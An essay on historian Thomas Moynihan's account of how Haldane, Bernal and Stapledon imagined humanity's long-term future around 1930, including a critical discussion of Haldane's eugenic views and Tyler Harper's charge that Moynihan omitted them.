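# Thomas Moynihan on Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon: how interwar writers imagined humanity's long future

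## What does Thomas Moynihan say was new about the futures imagined around 1930?

Between the two world wars, several British scientists and writers tried to work out what might become of humanity over millions of years. J.B.S. Haldane (1892–1964), a geneticist and biochemist, predicted in *Daedalus, or Science and the Future*, published at the end of 1923, that people would one day grow babies outside the body. J.D. Bernal (1901–1971), a crystallographer and Marxist, wrote *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) about settling space and replacing most of the human body with machinery. Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950), a philosopher who turned to fiction, told the future history of the human species in *Last and First Men* (1930) and of minds throughout the cosmos in *Star Maker* (1937).

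Readers today would class much of this as transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to go beyond present human limits, or as the study of existential risk, meaning any risk that would end humanity or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan says that Haldane and Bernal were the first to combine such ideas, around 1930, and that Stapledon developed the combination further.

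Moynihan has a doctorate from Oriel College, Oxford, and is a research affiliate of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's profile *Thomas Moynihan*. He finished the doctorate, on how people have conceived of human extinction, in 2018, worked with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and turned the research into the book *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020). He came to the subject from English literature, where he had learned to distrust stories of progress. He explained in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* that he looked for ideas that had clearly improved over time, and found hundreds of books on the history of apocalypse but none on the history of human extinction. Moynihan therefore set out to write *X-Risk* as a history of progress, and historians who do that tend to look for firsts.

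### Why earlier people could not think of extinction

In *Why a History of the Future?*, the introduction to *X-Risk*, Moynihan gives the book's main contention: human extinction is a comparatively new idea, and for most of the species' existence nobody could have had it. (He also promises the reader "Marxist crystallographers", which fits Bernal.)

Moynihan distinguishes human extinction from the end of the world that people have always predicted. An apocalypse, such as the Christian Day of Judgement, completes a moral order: God sorts the good from the bad, and minds of some kind carry on afterwards. Human extinction is the permanent end of the species in a universe that carries on without it, and it involves no such judgement. In *Humanity's Uncertain Future*, an episode of the FUTURES Podcast, he called apocalypse "the sense of an ending" and extinction "the ending of sense". If judgement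 comes whatever anyone does, people can't forfeit the final good by being careless, but a careless species can go extinct.

Losing faith in God was not enough to produce the modern idea. The Roman poet Lucretius was a materialist who wrote that the world would one day perish, and he still denied that a dying kind could have a last member. Moynihan blames the principle of plenitude, the old assumption that whatever can exist will exist, so that nothing valuable is lost for good. In 80,000 Hours' interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he separated three strengths of it:

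- whatever can happen will happen;
- whatever can happen will happen reliably and repeatedly;
- everything that can happen is happening now, and always will be.

The middle version is enough to rule out extinction. Humans exist, so they are possible, and whatever is possible recurs. If humans vanish, they will therefore come back, however long the gap. The argument doesn't depend on any premise about God or the worth of human beings, so even pagans who thought rather little of humanity could accept it. Roman naturalists recorded the disappearance of a plant that people had used as a contraceptive, but according to Moynihan they thought the loss was only local.

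The assumption persisted after Copernican astronomy. Astronomers came to accept that planets could perish, but they believed humanoids lived on other planets, so the loss of one Earth seemed to matter little.

On Moynihan's account, the separation of facts from values finally made extinction a serious idea. Medieval thinkers pictured the cosmos as nested spheres with hell at the centre and ranks of angels above, so its physical layout was also a moral ranking. An empty region would have been a moral fault, so people concluded that it was physically impossible. By the 1790s the bones of mammoths and mastodons had persuaded most naturalists that whole species had died out. Meanwhile philosophers, above all Kant, were teaching readers to notice when their wishes had shaped their theories. If value depends on creatures who make judgements, and nothing in nature protects those creatures, their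 disappearance is both possible and terrible. Moynihan thinks people began to treat it as a real possibility because they had grasped how bad it would be.

Bernal opened *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929, reissued 1970) with nearly the same distinction. He wrote that there are "two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate", and that human reason has never learnt to separate them. Moynihan, by contrast, credits the Enlightenment with much of that separation.

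Moynihan has proposed testing his history by looking for an author of 300 BC who wrote about humanity's future with the insight or detail of the present-day philosopher Toby Ord. He adapted the test from Haldane, who said that a rabbit fossil from the Precambrian would shake his confidence in evolution. Moynihan concedes that his test demands a lot of a counterexample. It surely demands more than it needs to, since an ancient writer who merely accepted that humanity could vanish and never return would already be awkward for his account.

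### The entries for c.1930 and 1937

Moynihan makes the claim about the interwar writers in a timeline he adapted from the book. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) divides the history into four phases.

| Phase | Dates | What people assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Indestructible value | Prehistory–1600 | Nature eventually restores whatever it loses |
| Cosmic nonchalance | 1600–1800 | Planets may perish, but humanoids live on others |
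| Cosmic loneliness | 1800–1950 | Much of the universe may be lifeless; extinction is plausible and irreversible, though not pressing |
| Astronomical value | c.1950–present | Nuclear weapons make extinction a question of policy |

Haldane, Bernal and Stapledon come near the end of the third phase. Under "c.1930", Moynihan credits Haldane and Bernal with the "first coherent synthesis" of ideas about long-term potential, existential risk, space colonisation, astroengineering (construction on the scale of planets and stars), transhumanism, bioenhancement (improving the body by biological means) and "civilizational pitfalls". He also cites Haldane alone for the point that if humanity survived a collapse of civilisation, nothing would guarantee that an advanced civilisation would arise again.

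In his entry for 1937, Moynihan writes that Stapledon "further synthesizes" these ideas in *Star Maker* into a "comparative study of omnicide" (human extinction through human action). He leaves out *Last and First Men*, although Stapledon published it in 1930, the date of the earlier entry.

In the c.1930 entry of his timeline, Moynihan presents the combination of the seven ideas as new, rather than the ideas themselves. The same timeline credits several of them to earlier writers, including the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. Moynihan credits the combination to two men together, so it is unclear how many of the seven ideas each man held. He also uses later vocabulary, since by his own dating the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" only in 2002.

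Moynihan gives a reason to be cautious about the word "first". Palaeontologists know that the fossil record is incomplete, so they do not assume that the oldest known fossil of a species was its first member. They call this the Signor–Lipps effect, and Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that he tries to apply a similar principle to ideas. By that standard, a "first coherent synthesis" is the earliest one he has found. Hear This Idea published a shorter timeline, taken largely from *X-Risk*, that keeps *Star Maker* but omits the c.1930 entry, though the same page recommends Bernal's book.

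### What changed after 1900

Moynihan attributes the timing of the synthesis partly to the First World War. He told the FUTURES Podcast that people had worried about natural disasters ending humanity since about 1750, but that worry about humans doing it themselves began around 1900 and grew after the war. In the timeline, he names Winston Churchill among those who considered the possibility after 1918. They still thought it remote, and most people still believed that something like humans would evolve again.

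From 1923 to 1931 the editor C.K. Ogden ran a series of short books called To-day and To-morrow for the London firm Kegan Paul, with 110 volumes by more than a hundred authors. Each author described the present state of a subject and then projected its future, usually about a lifetime ahead and sometimes much further. Haldane's *Daedalus* was the first volume and Bernal's book was a later one. Ego Media's *The To-Day and To-Morrow Book Series, 1923–1931* calls the series "speculative nonfiction" and traces borrowings within it. Several contributors took up Haldane's artificial wombs, and a 1924 volume on radio, *Wireless Possibilities*, may have given Bernal his working title, "Possibilities". The synthesis may therefore not have been the work of two men alone. They were contributing to a discussion among many authors, and some of the ideas may have been combined there.

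In *Creatures of the dawn*, an essay for BBC Future, Moynihan (2021) also treats radioactivity as the origin of long-term thinking on a grand scale. Victorian physicists believed that the Sun made its heat by shrinking under its own weight and so could not shine for long. In 1854 Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth would freeze in 300,000 years. By the last decades of the century physicists had settled on the low tens of millions of years. Then in March 1903 Marie and Pierre Curie showed that radium continuously gives off heat from inside its own atoms, and within months an astronomer suggested that the Sun might draw on a similar source. By 1920 experts thought the Sun could shine for 15 billion years. During the 1920s the British physicist James Jeans raised the figure to a trillion.

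Jeans's estimate of a trillion years remaining is more than three million times Kelvin's 300,000, and it made humanity seem far younger. In a 1928 lecture, which a newspaper reported under the headline *Man Still a Babe*, Jeans put the human past at 300,000 years. Kelvin's estimate would place a species of that age halfway through its life, while Jeans's would make it equivalent to a person who will live to eighty and is now just under thirteen minutes old.

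In *The Universe Around Us* (1929), Jeans asks the reader to imagine climbing Cleopatra's Needle, an obelisk about 20 metres high, and laying a penny on top with a postage stamp on the penny. In the newspaper extract *How Old Is Civilisation?*, the height of the whole structure represents the age of the Earth, the penny and stamp together represent the time humans have existed, and the stamp alone represents civilisation. The reader then adds a second stamp for the next 5,000 years, and keeps adding more until the pile is as high as Mont Blanc. That height understates a trillion years, which would take 200 million stamps at 5,000 years each. If each stamp is a tenth of a millimetre thick, the pile would be 20 kilometres high, about four times the height of Mont Blanc.

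From this Jeans also drew a conclusion about achievement. The first stamp represented what humanity had done, and the mountain represented what it might do if future achievement is proportional to time on Earth. That condition, which appears in another extract in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, is a large assumption that astronomy cannot establish.

Scientists have since abandoned Jeans's estimate of a trillion years. Astronomers cut the Sun's expected lifetime to 5 billion years in the 1960s, and Moynihan reported in 2021 that many scientists expected complex life on Earth to last less than 1 billion. Newer models give longer estimates. Graham and colleagues, in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024), calculated that land plants could last up to 1.6–1.86 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly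 Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) tested that result against a wide range of assumptions about weathering on the sea floor and found that a lifespan of more than about a billion years was "very likely". The upper limit in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) is about 1.8 billion. Jeans's estimate was therefore at least five hundred times too high. His main point still holds, because even one billion years is over three thousand times his estimate of the human past.

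Atomic energy also made travel between the stars look feasible, so humanity's future need not end with the Sun. In 1927 Haldane wrote that a civilisation able to move from star to star could last 80 trillion years. But from 1903 onwards scientists and newspapers also voiced the fear that splitting an atom might make the whole planet explode. When an engineer at Sheffield University boasted in 1924 that he was about to split one, terrified people wrote begging him to stop. Moynihan argues that the same discovery let people see both a vast future and a way humans could lose it. His quotations are good evidence of the mood among scientists and journalists, but weaker evidence that this mood shaped Haldane and Bernal in particular. Haldane's figure does show that he, at least, was thinking on that scale.

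### Moynihan's later versions

Moynihan's emphasis has shifted since 2020. The BBC essay centres on the American geologist Thomas Chrowder Chamberlin, whom he calls "probably the first 'longtermist'". Longtermism is the view that affecting the far future for the better is a key moral priority of the present. By 1903, twenty years before *Daedalus*, Chamberlin was arguing that the best actions are those whose good effects compound over long ages. Haldane has a smaller part in the essay, and Bernal and Stapledon do not appear. Moynihan has also told 80,000 Hours that his book had given humanity too much unique significance.

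Moynihan (2025), in *The bookends of time*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, retells the story as the slow replacement of eternity by bounded time, and names none of the three interwar writers. He also gives Charles Darwin a different role. In the 2020 timeline, early evolutionary theory made people confident of improvement, and fear of degeneration pushed fear of extinction aside. In the 2025 essay, Darwin proved that a lost species never returns. These accounts can both be true, since the first describes how the Victorians understood the theory and the second describes what follows from it, but the second gives Darwin a far larger place in the discovery of extinction.

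In the new version, the old belief in recurrence also lasts longer. Moynihan had told the FUTURES Podcast that plenitude collapsed two or three centuries ago, though it persisted in certain ways. In *The bookends of time* he says people trusted in other Earths and other humanities until at least the early twentieth century. His example from 1929, the year of Bernal's book, is the Nobel-winning physicist Robert Millikan, who expected that on some Earth, "it matters not which", human development might still be going on billions of years hence. That hope relied on an eternal universe, which only the Big Bang theory ruled out. Georges Lemaître proposed the theory in 1931, and it took decades to prevail. This doesn't contradict the c.1930 entry, but it means Haldane and Bernal were writing while respectable scientists could still count on a second chance somewhere. Haldane's warning that a fallen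 civilisation might never rise again went against that confidence.

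## What future did Haldane foresee for human biology, and does Moynihan understate its eugenics?

Haldane read *Daedalus* to the Heretics, a Cambridge discussion society, on 4 February 1923. An expanded version came out in London late that year and in New York in April 1924, so sources date the book to either year. Haldane (1924), in *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*, starts with two memories. The first is of a battle in 1915, where the shell smoke is so much more conspicuous than the soldiers that he wonders whether the men are its servants. In the second, he and two other guests at a dance in India are looking at a new star. The popular explanation was a collision, but Haldane suggests that the inhabitants of some planet may have blown it up in an experiment with radioactivity. Moynihan documents the fear of such an explosion mainly among journalists and physicists, but Haldane evidently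 knew of it too.

He then asks whether anyone could stop scientific research, and thinks it unlikely. Capitalists, he argues, protect scientists because research pays, and rival nations would want its advantages even if they gave up war. He therefore tries to work out where the research will lead.

### Ectogenesis

Haldane expected biology to change human life more than physics or chemistry would. He thought H.G. Wells was a generation out of date, because Wells had formed his ideas when flying and radio were still scientific problems, and by 1923 they were commercial ones. Applied physics would go on making travel, light and communication cheaper, but biology could change how people relate to their own bodies and to each other.

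Haldane counts six "biological inventions" so far. Four are prehistoric: the domestication of animals, of plants and of the fungi that make alcohol, and a shift in sexual attraction towards women's faces and breasts. The two modern ones are killing bacteria and contraception. He argues that people greet a new machine as blasphemy but a new biological practice as perversion, and that they eventually surround the practice with ritual. His example is drinking milk, which seems odd once one imagines drinking some other secretion of a cow. Haldane is preparing readers to distrust their disgust at his next prediction.

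He makes that prediction in an imagined essay that "a rather stupid undergraduate" will read to his supervisor 150 years later. In the student's history, two scientists named Dupont and Schwarz produce the first child by ectogenesis, Haldane's word for growing embryos outside the body, in 1951. They take an ovary from the victim of an aeroplane accident, keep it alive for five years and fertilise several of its eggs. Feeding the embryo is harder, and they work out how to do it only in the fourth year. Later technicians can keep an ovary producing an egg a month for twenty years, and they can fertilise nine in ten of the eggs and grow the embryos to term. By 1968 France is producing 60,000 children a year this way, despite opposition from the Pope and the Caliph. In the student's own time, women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of British children.

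On those figures one ovary could supply more than 200 children, so a small number of donors could be the parents of a whole generation. In the student's account, the authorities choose only a small proportion of men and women as ancestors, and each generation produces more first-class music and has fewer convictions for theft. He adds that without ectogenesis civilisation would soon have collapsed, because in almost every country the "less desirable" members of the population were having more children than the rest.

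Haldane had reservations about this future, but he thought parts of it likely. His narrator, a dim student, admits that the effects of separating love from reproduction are "by no means wholly satisfactory". Speaking for himself, Haldane hopes that family life may survive, and says ectogenesis would be intolerable under the existing relations between classes and sexes. He also ridicules the "eugenic official" who would assign people their partners, calling him a compound of policeman, priest and procurer. But he immediately adds that the eugenist's ends will probably be reached by a very different method, which the student's essay describes. Still speaking for himself, he says selective breeding might one day change a nation's character as quickly as its institutions. He imagines election posters that promise more musicians, or a prehensile tail for the voter's great-grandchildren.

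The book's title comes from Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth who built the Minotaur's labyrinth and invented flying. Zeus chained Prometheus to a rock for stealing fire, but no god punished Daedalus, even though he caused the death of Zeus's son Minos. For Haldane, this makes Daedalus the first modern man, the first to show that a scientist need not care about gods. Haldane ends the book by predicting that scientists will come to resemble Daedalus, each conscious of a "ghastly mission" and proud of it.

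Haldane explains the mission a few pages earlier. He thinks most virtues are matters of degree, so when scientists enlarge human power, acts that used to be good become bad. In his examples, patriotism was admirable until people improved their weapons, and resignation in an epidemic was a religious virtue until doctors understood hygiene. He concludes that science can undermine any moral code, and that the future is hopeful only "if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers". He says nobody can tell whether humanity will survive those powers.

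### "The Last Judgment"

Four years later Haldane took up the question of survival directly in "The Last Judgment", the final essay of *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (Haldane, 1927). It begins by surveying natural disasters and reads rather like a modern inventory of risks. The Sun might split in two or explode, a comet might strike, or a passing body might drag the Earth out of its orbit. He puts the odds against that last event in the next million years at more than a thousand to one. Then he describes the end he considers most probable, in the form of a broadcast to children on Venus some 40 million years from now.

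The trouble starts when Haldane's humans use up their coal and oil within a few centuries, although they foresee the shortage, and turn to the tides for power. Friction from the tides slows the Earth's rotation and pushes the Moon further away. At the natural rate, the day would become as long as the month after 50 billion years. Haldane's humans build so many tide engines that this happens before the year 18 million, nearly 3,000 times sooner.

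A day now lasts as long as 48 days once did. During the long nights snow builds up into glaciers, and most trees and almost all wild mammals, birds and reptiles die out. People need even more power for heating and cooling, so they draw on the tides raised by the Sun, which slows the Earth further. The Earth now turns more slowly than the Moon orbits it, so tidal friction starts to bring the Moon back. By the year 36 million the Moon is at a fifth of its original distance. Eventually the Earth's gravity tears it apart. The fragments bury the tropics many kilometres deep and the oceans boil.

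In Haldane's story, humanity has several million years' warning that the Moon will break up. By the year five million, people live for about 3,000 years, have almost abolished pain, and have largely given up scientific discovery for art, music and personal relationships. Most of them mind the extinction of their species less than their own deaths. Late in the story, some still doubt that the break-up will kill them.

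A few hundred thousand people decide that "though men died, man should live for ever". After 284 failures an expedition lands on Venus and reports on conditions there before its members die. The planet is too hot and has too little oxygen, so the volunteers breed descendants who can live on it. They select the parents in each generation, and anyone unwilling may leave. In ten thousand years they have a race that can survive on a tenth of the Earth's oxygen pressure, with a body temperature six degrees higher. Adapting to greater heat takes much longer. Pride, pity and personal preference in mating also gradually disappear. Of the 1,734 ships they send, 11 land satisfactorily, and the crews of eight become the ancestors of the new population.

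Venus already has life of its own. Most of its molecules are mirror images of those in terrestrial bodies, so the settlers can use it only as a source of fat, and some of it is dangerous to them. One ship carries bacteria that scientists have spent ten thousand years designing to attack it. The settlers use them to destroy everything that lived there before. The narrator reports this in a few sentences and without regret. He is equally calm about the last crew to arrive, who can no longer have fertile children with the settlers and whom the settlers use for experiments. (Stapledon took up the migration to Venus in *Last and First Men*.)

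The Venusians have given themselves a sense that picks up radio waves, through which the voice of the community reaches them whether they are awake or asleep. They intend to resettle the Earth and then colonise Jupiter. To prepare for Jupiter, they are breeding short, thick-boned people and spinning each generation in centrifuges that kill the less suitable. In about 250 million years the Sun will pass through a region where stars are closer together, and they hope to reach one. The galaxy should last at least 80 trillion years, two million times as long as the history they have just told, so they regard the end of the Earth as a negligible episode. Before the galaxy ends, they want their descendants to control all the matter in it that can support life.

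In an epilogue, Haldane calls Venusian society "a monstrous ant-heap" and places his own ideal between it and that of the pleasure-seekers on Earth. But he doesn't reject the Venusians' values altogether. He closes by saying that either humanity will show that the individual's value is negligible compared with humanity's destiny, or "man and all his works will perish eternally". Moynihan's case for Haldane is strong here, because in one essay Haldane describes a vast possible future, a human-made catastrophe that could prevent it, and an escape through space travel and directed evolution.

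### Would a lost civilisation return?

Moynihan's timeline also credits Haldane with warning that a civilisation might never recover from a collapse. The warning matters because a collapse that people recover from is a very long delay, not an existential risk.

Moynihan gives no source for the remark, and it appears in neither *Daedalus* nor "The Last Judgment". Haldane twice leans the other way in *Daedalus*. He writes that a worldwide collapse would in all probability "only postpone the problem for a few thousand years". Later he expects that if a world war made a world state impossible, humanity would get another opportunity after a couple of thousand years, a period he calls negligible to a student of geology. So in 1923 he shared the general confidence that civilisation would recover.

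The closest parallel to the remark in "The Last Judgment" is the fate of Britain, whose people exhaust their coal and vanish from history while other peoples carry on. Moynihan's date of c.1930 would better fit a later essay, such as "Man's Destiny", which Haldane (1932) included in *The Inequality of Man*. The title and date make that essay a reasonable place to look, but they don't establish that it contains the remark. If Haldane did come to doubt that civilisation would recover, he had changed his mind since *Daedalus*.

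### The Moon forecast

In his BBC essay, Moynihan also uses "The Last Judgment" to show how badly good forecasters can do. He points out that Haldane, one of the most skilled forecasters of his generation, portrayed return trips from the Moon as beyond human reach until AD 8,000,000. Apollo 11 made one in 1969, 42 years after Haldane's essay. Moynihan pairs Haldane with the chemist Frederick Soddy, who in 1919 could only hope that nobody would learn to weaponise atomic energy until humanity was prudent enough not to misuse it. He concludes that people today are in the same position with artificial intelligence and synthetic biology. Nobody knows when engineering a deadly pathogen will become easy enough to threaten everyone, so societies should prepare before it does.

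In the story, two expeditions have reached the Moon by the year eight million and mapped its far side, but their crews died there because they could not get back. Haldane's first readers were unsure whether to take the essay as a forecast. A London news report of April 1927 in Papers Past described the flight to Venus as something he "predicted", and in the same sentence called the piece a "fantasy". The report also wrongly stated that most of the human race escaped, when in the story most stay behind and die. The reviewer for The Spectator (1927) called the essay "a fantastical forecast" that Haldane did not mean seriously.

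The Moon date shows what Haldane was willing to imagine but is poor evidence of what he expected, though his own comments point both ways. He sets out rules for "every attempt, however fantastic, to forecast the future", and says he believes the numbers in his story are correct. But those numbers come from the physics of tides, which has no bearing on when engineers will build a good rocket. He chose 40 million years because he could imagine human bodies changing over that span and could not imagine ten times as much. The plot also needs space travel to come late, since people who could leave easily would have little to fear from the Moon. In *Daedalus*, he said he could form no conjecture about whether interplanetary communication was possible.

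A better example is in *Daedalus*, where Haldane says in his own voice, citing thermodynamics, that he does not much believe in the commercial possibility of induced radioactivity. Nuclear power stations were generating electricity about thirty years later. In the same book, he teased Wells for having predicted in 1902 only that aircraft would be useful in war by 1950.

Forecasters also sometimes expect breakthroughs too soon, as they did with ectogenesis. The student dates the first ectogenetic child to 1951. Scientists had grown human embryos outside the body for 13 days by 2016, and in 2017 they tested an artificial womb for premature babies on lambs. Chloe Romanis, who teaches biolaw at Durham University, told a centenary event that ectogenesis as Haldane envisaged it was still not scientifically possible, according to Progress Educational Trust's *100 Years of Daedalus*. Moynihan's advice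 to prepare early still holds, because preparing too late for a dangerous technology is usually worse than preparing too soon. His examples support the claim that predicted dates are unreliable, but they don't show that breakthroughs generally arrive earlier than predicted.

### Harper's criticism

Tyler Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, criticises Moynihan's *X-Risk* in *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books. He reports that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages, and calls the omission dangerous and "obviously intentional". According to Harper, Moynihan describes Haldane's programme as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Harper also says Moynihan presents ectogenesis as anticipating Shulamith Firestone, the American radical feminist who wanted technology to free women from childbearing,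 without mentioning that Haldane conceived it as a tool of eugenics.

Harper extends the charge to Stapledon, whom Moynihan much admires, and calls Stapledon's fiction "eugenics-soaked". In a 1931 broadcast, "The Remaking of Man", Stapledon spoke rapturously of eugenic futures and also warned that some accident might "disinfect the earth of the microbe, man". Harper considers this combination typical of the period. He quotes British writers who presented eugenics as the way to save civilisation or the species, and argues that today's research on existential risk has inherited their outlook.

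The text of *Daedalus* supports Harper on ectogenesis. The student credits the technique with saving civilisation through selection, and never mentions sparing women the pain of childbirth. The feminist reading still has some merit, and ectogenesis could be both a feminist idea and a breeding scheme. Haldane says that separating reproduction from sexual love would make mankind "free in an altogether new sense", and he saw that existing relations between the sexes would have to change. Max Saunders, a professor of English at King's College London, calls ectogenesis a possible "feminist thought experiment" in Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact*.

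Harper's use of the closing line is less fair. He quotes the "ghastly mission" just after the passage on the fertility of the less desirable, as though the mission were eugenics, but Haldane was writing about the scientist's effect on religion and morals in general.

Saunders also defends Haldane more broadly, saying he was "vocally opposed to forced sterilization" and scathing about eugenics. The best source for checking this is "Eugenics and Social Reform", an essay in the same collection as "The Last Judgment". Haldane complains there that the extreme right in Britain and enemies of liberty in America are misusing the science of heredity. He warns that governments would probably apply eugenic laws unjustly to the poor. He also objects that sterilising everyone affected by what his contemporaries called hereditary feeble-mindedness would take hundreds of generations to eliminate it, because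 unaffected people transmit much of it.

Suppose, for example, that a condition appears only in people who inherit two copies of a gene variant, and that one person in 10,000 has it. If people mate at random, one in 100 copies of the gene in the population is this variant, and about one person in 50 carries a single copy of it without knowing. If a government sterilised everyone with the condition in every generation, the variant's frequency would take 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years, to halve.

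But Haldane shared many of the eugenicists' worries. He says all investigators agree that mental capacity is strongly hereditary. He gives pre-war figures of 95 births a year for every thousand married teachers under 55, against 267 for general labourers, and calls the faster breeding of the unskilled "an evil". His remedies are socialist: better schools and housing, scholarships, the break-up of large estates, and birth control for the poor. Yet he concludes that civilisation "stands in real danger from over-production of 'undermen'". He applies the same reasoning to race, and writes that emancipation "saved" the United States from having twice its present black population. Haldane therefore shared the student's fear in *Daedalus*, and stated it in his own voice four years later. He opposed the eugenics movement's politics and its compulsion but shared its aim, and Saunders's defence covers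 only his opposition.

Harper grants that eugenics was not a single movement, that Haldane was a staunch anti-imperialist, and that people who want to prevent human extinction have laudable aims. He had met Moynihan on a panel and found him thoughtful and modest. That impression is hard to reconcile with calling the omission "obviously intentional", and a missing word cannot show why an author left it out. The word is also missing from Moynihan's timeline, which refers to "bioenhancement" and "transhumanism", and from his BBC essay, which appeared the day before Harper's review and so cannot be a reply to it. No published reply from Moynihan to Harper has come to light, though one may exist.

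The omission doesn't affect the dates, so Haldane could still have been among the first to combine these ideas. But leaving out selective breeding misdescribes what he combined, because breeding connects the other parts. In *Daedalus* it prevents a collapse, and in "The Last Judgment" it enables people to live on Venus. "Bioenhancement" suggests treating a person to improve them. Haldane mentioned that possibility in connection with glands and drugs, but he mainly proposed choosing who would have descendants.

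Leaving out eugenics also hides other writers who may have been first. Harper quotes the philosopher F.C.S. Schiller, who wrote in 1924, in the same series as *Daedalus*, that humanity's future had always been precarious because it might use its knowledge "to improve or to ruin itself". Schiller hoped eugenics would bring the improvement. His view already combines humanity's potential, its possible failure and self-directed evolution, though Harper quotes nothing from him about space.

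Many eugenicists were wrong about much of the biology and often proposed cruel measures, but on Moynihan's own terms they belong in his history. He could answer that most of Harper's writers feared degeneration or the fall of civilisation, as several of Harper's quotations show, and that in his timeline he treats fear of degeneration as a distraction from extinction. But he also credits Haldane and Bernal there with ideas about existential risk, which is broader than extinction, and many eugenicists believed they were trying to prevent a permanent decline.

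## Did Bernal and Stapledon think that leaving Earth and remaking the body would save humanity?

Haldane relied on selective breeding to fit people for other planets. Bernal thought breeding too slow and preferred open space to planets, so he proposed surgery and artificial worlds in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. The title names Christianity's three traditional enemies of the soul, which Bernal uses to mean physical nature, the human body, and people's own desires and fears. He considers progress against each one as though the other two did not change, and then combines the results. A year later Stapledon published a novel in which people go through many of the same changes, and leaving Earth keeps humanity alive but never makes it safe.

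### The World

Bernal begins with energy. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a species that stays on the surface wastes nearly all of it. People living in space could collect far more. He suggests rockets to leave the Earth, then ships with metal sails covering acres, which sunlight would push as far as Neptune's orbit.

Bernal expects the first bases to be repair stations, because a damaged ship could hardly survive a landing on Earth. Scientists would join the crews, followed by anyone dissatisfied with life on Earth. Each permanent colony would be a hollow globe about ten miles across. The builders would attach a small asteroid to a spacecraft, hollow out the asteroid and make the first shell from its rock. Sunlight would pass through a hard, transparent skin to a layer where a fluid resembling chlorophyll turned carbon dioxide into carbohydrates.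 The next layer, perhaps a quarter of a mile thick, would store solid oxygen, ice and carbon or hydrocarbons. The machinery for air, food and waste would lie beneath it.

In the middle of the sphere, 20,000 or 30,000 people would live without gravity and move around with short wings. Bernal thinks they would need no more government than hotel guests do. He says an interior eight miles across would be as roomy as a square of countryside 150 miles on each side, if people on the ground use only the lowest fifty feet of air. His arithmetic is about right. The sphere would hold 268 cubic miles, which at a depth of fifty feet would cover a square 168 miles on each side. Each resident would have the equivalent of roughly one square mile.

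The colonists would probably multiply their globes by building each new one against the outside of an old one and separating them when the new one could support itself. As the globes became numerous, they would compete for sunlight and asteroids. This competition, or the knowledge that the Sun was about to fail, would lead some colony to set out for another star, on a voyage of hundreds or thousands of years that only the travellers' descendants would finish. Eventually people would turn the stars into efficient heat engines and greatly prolong the life of the universe.

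Bernal wants humanity to leave Earth mainly for energy and room to grow. Safety is a minor reason, though he mentions the Sun's failure and complains that people on Earth depend on "the caprices of geological epochs".

### The Flesh

Bernal thinks civilised workers hardly need most of their bodies. Their limbs, he says, use nine-tenths of the energy in their food and also need exercise, while the work that matters goes on in the brain. He calls his account of how the body might be remade a fable, because surgery and biochemistry were too young for exact prediction. It starts with the healthy, long-lived person whom "the doctors, the eugenists and the public health officers" hope to produce. Bernal therefore treats the aims of eugenics as an insufficient first step.

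Bernal imagines that sooner or later an eminent physiologist will break his neck or wear out his body, and will have to choose between abandoning his body and dying. Surgeons could keep his brain alive with a supply of fresh blood, which Bernal notes experimenters had already done with a dog. They would also connect its nerves to instruments, because a brain with no contact with the world would be as good as dead. If the first patients find their existence tolerable, people may come to have the operation routinely at the end of their ordinary lives.

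Bernal compares the new human life cycle to an insect's. People begin in one of Haldane's ectogenetic factories and spend 60 to 120 years as larvae, free to dance, write poetry and make love. They then go through a complicated and unpleasant series of operations, which corresponds to the chrysalis, and afterwards have to learn how to use their new senses and limbs. The adult is a brain in a short, rigid cylinder, bathed in fluid, with a machine in place of a heart, lungs and digestive system. Its eyes look into an optical box that connects to telescopes, microscopes and television. Its arms, arranged like a crab's, range from tiny manipulators to powerful levers. It might live for 300 years, or perhaps a thousand.

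If surgeons can join a nerve to an electrical device, they can also join one brain to another, by wire or by radio. Permanent connections would create what Bernal calls a compound mind. Each member keeps some individuality, because the connections within a brain are denser than those between brains. By the time a member dies, almost all its memories have passed into the common stock, and a new member takes its place, so the compound mind is immortal unless a cataclysm destroys it.

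Synthetic parts then gradually replace the living cells, until the new life "conserves none of the substance and all the spirit of the old". Bernal adds that consciousness may vanish, or that humanity may turn entirely into light, and he can't say whether that would be an end or a beginning. This counts as saving humanity only if the phrase is defined very broadly.

### The Devil

The first two enemies can't stop people who are determined to go on, but Bernal doubts that people will stay determined. They might lose the ability to think creatively or the wish to apply their thinking to progress. He worries less about the loss of ability. Specialists lose touch with one another and large research teams may stifle originality, but he expects better education and organisation to help with both.

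Desire is a harder problem. Following Freud, Bernal describes science and art as outlets for more primitive desires that people have failed to satisfy. If psychologists taught people to satisfy those desires directly, the species might settle permanently into eating, dancing and making love. Elsewhere in the chapter, he says humanity could become static until cosmic forces destroyed it. But he thinks psychology would more likely relieve people's inner conflicts and leave them more energy to transform the universe and themselves.

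People may also be afraid of such changes. Bernal expects most people to hate even his milder proposals, and admits that he felt the same distaste while imagining them. He thinks people will react more violently the faster the changes come, but that each change also gives more power to the people making it. So far, he says, the mechanisers have always won. A severe crisis in industrial civilisation could let their opponents win, and he suspects that one may be close. In a foreword dated November 1968, Bernal still called this the most important part of the book, though he found it too Freudian.

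### A divided humanity

Of Bernal's three subjects, leaving Earth and remaking the body fit together easily. A brain in a cylinder needs little oxygen or food, so it could do without the air-filled globes. Linked minds would want the room that space offers, since they would spread their instruments over immense distances, and they might perceive centuries as a single present. The third subject, psychology, is much less certain. Surgeons would probably alter the body before anyone understood the effects on the mind, and those effects might "wreck the whole organism".

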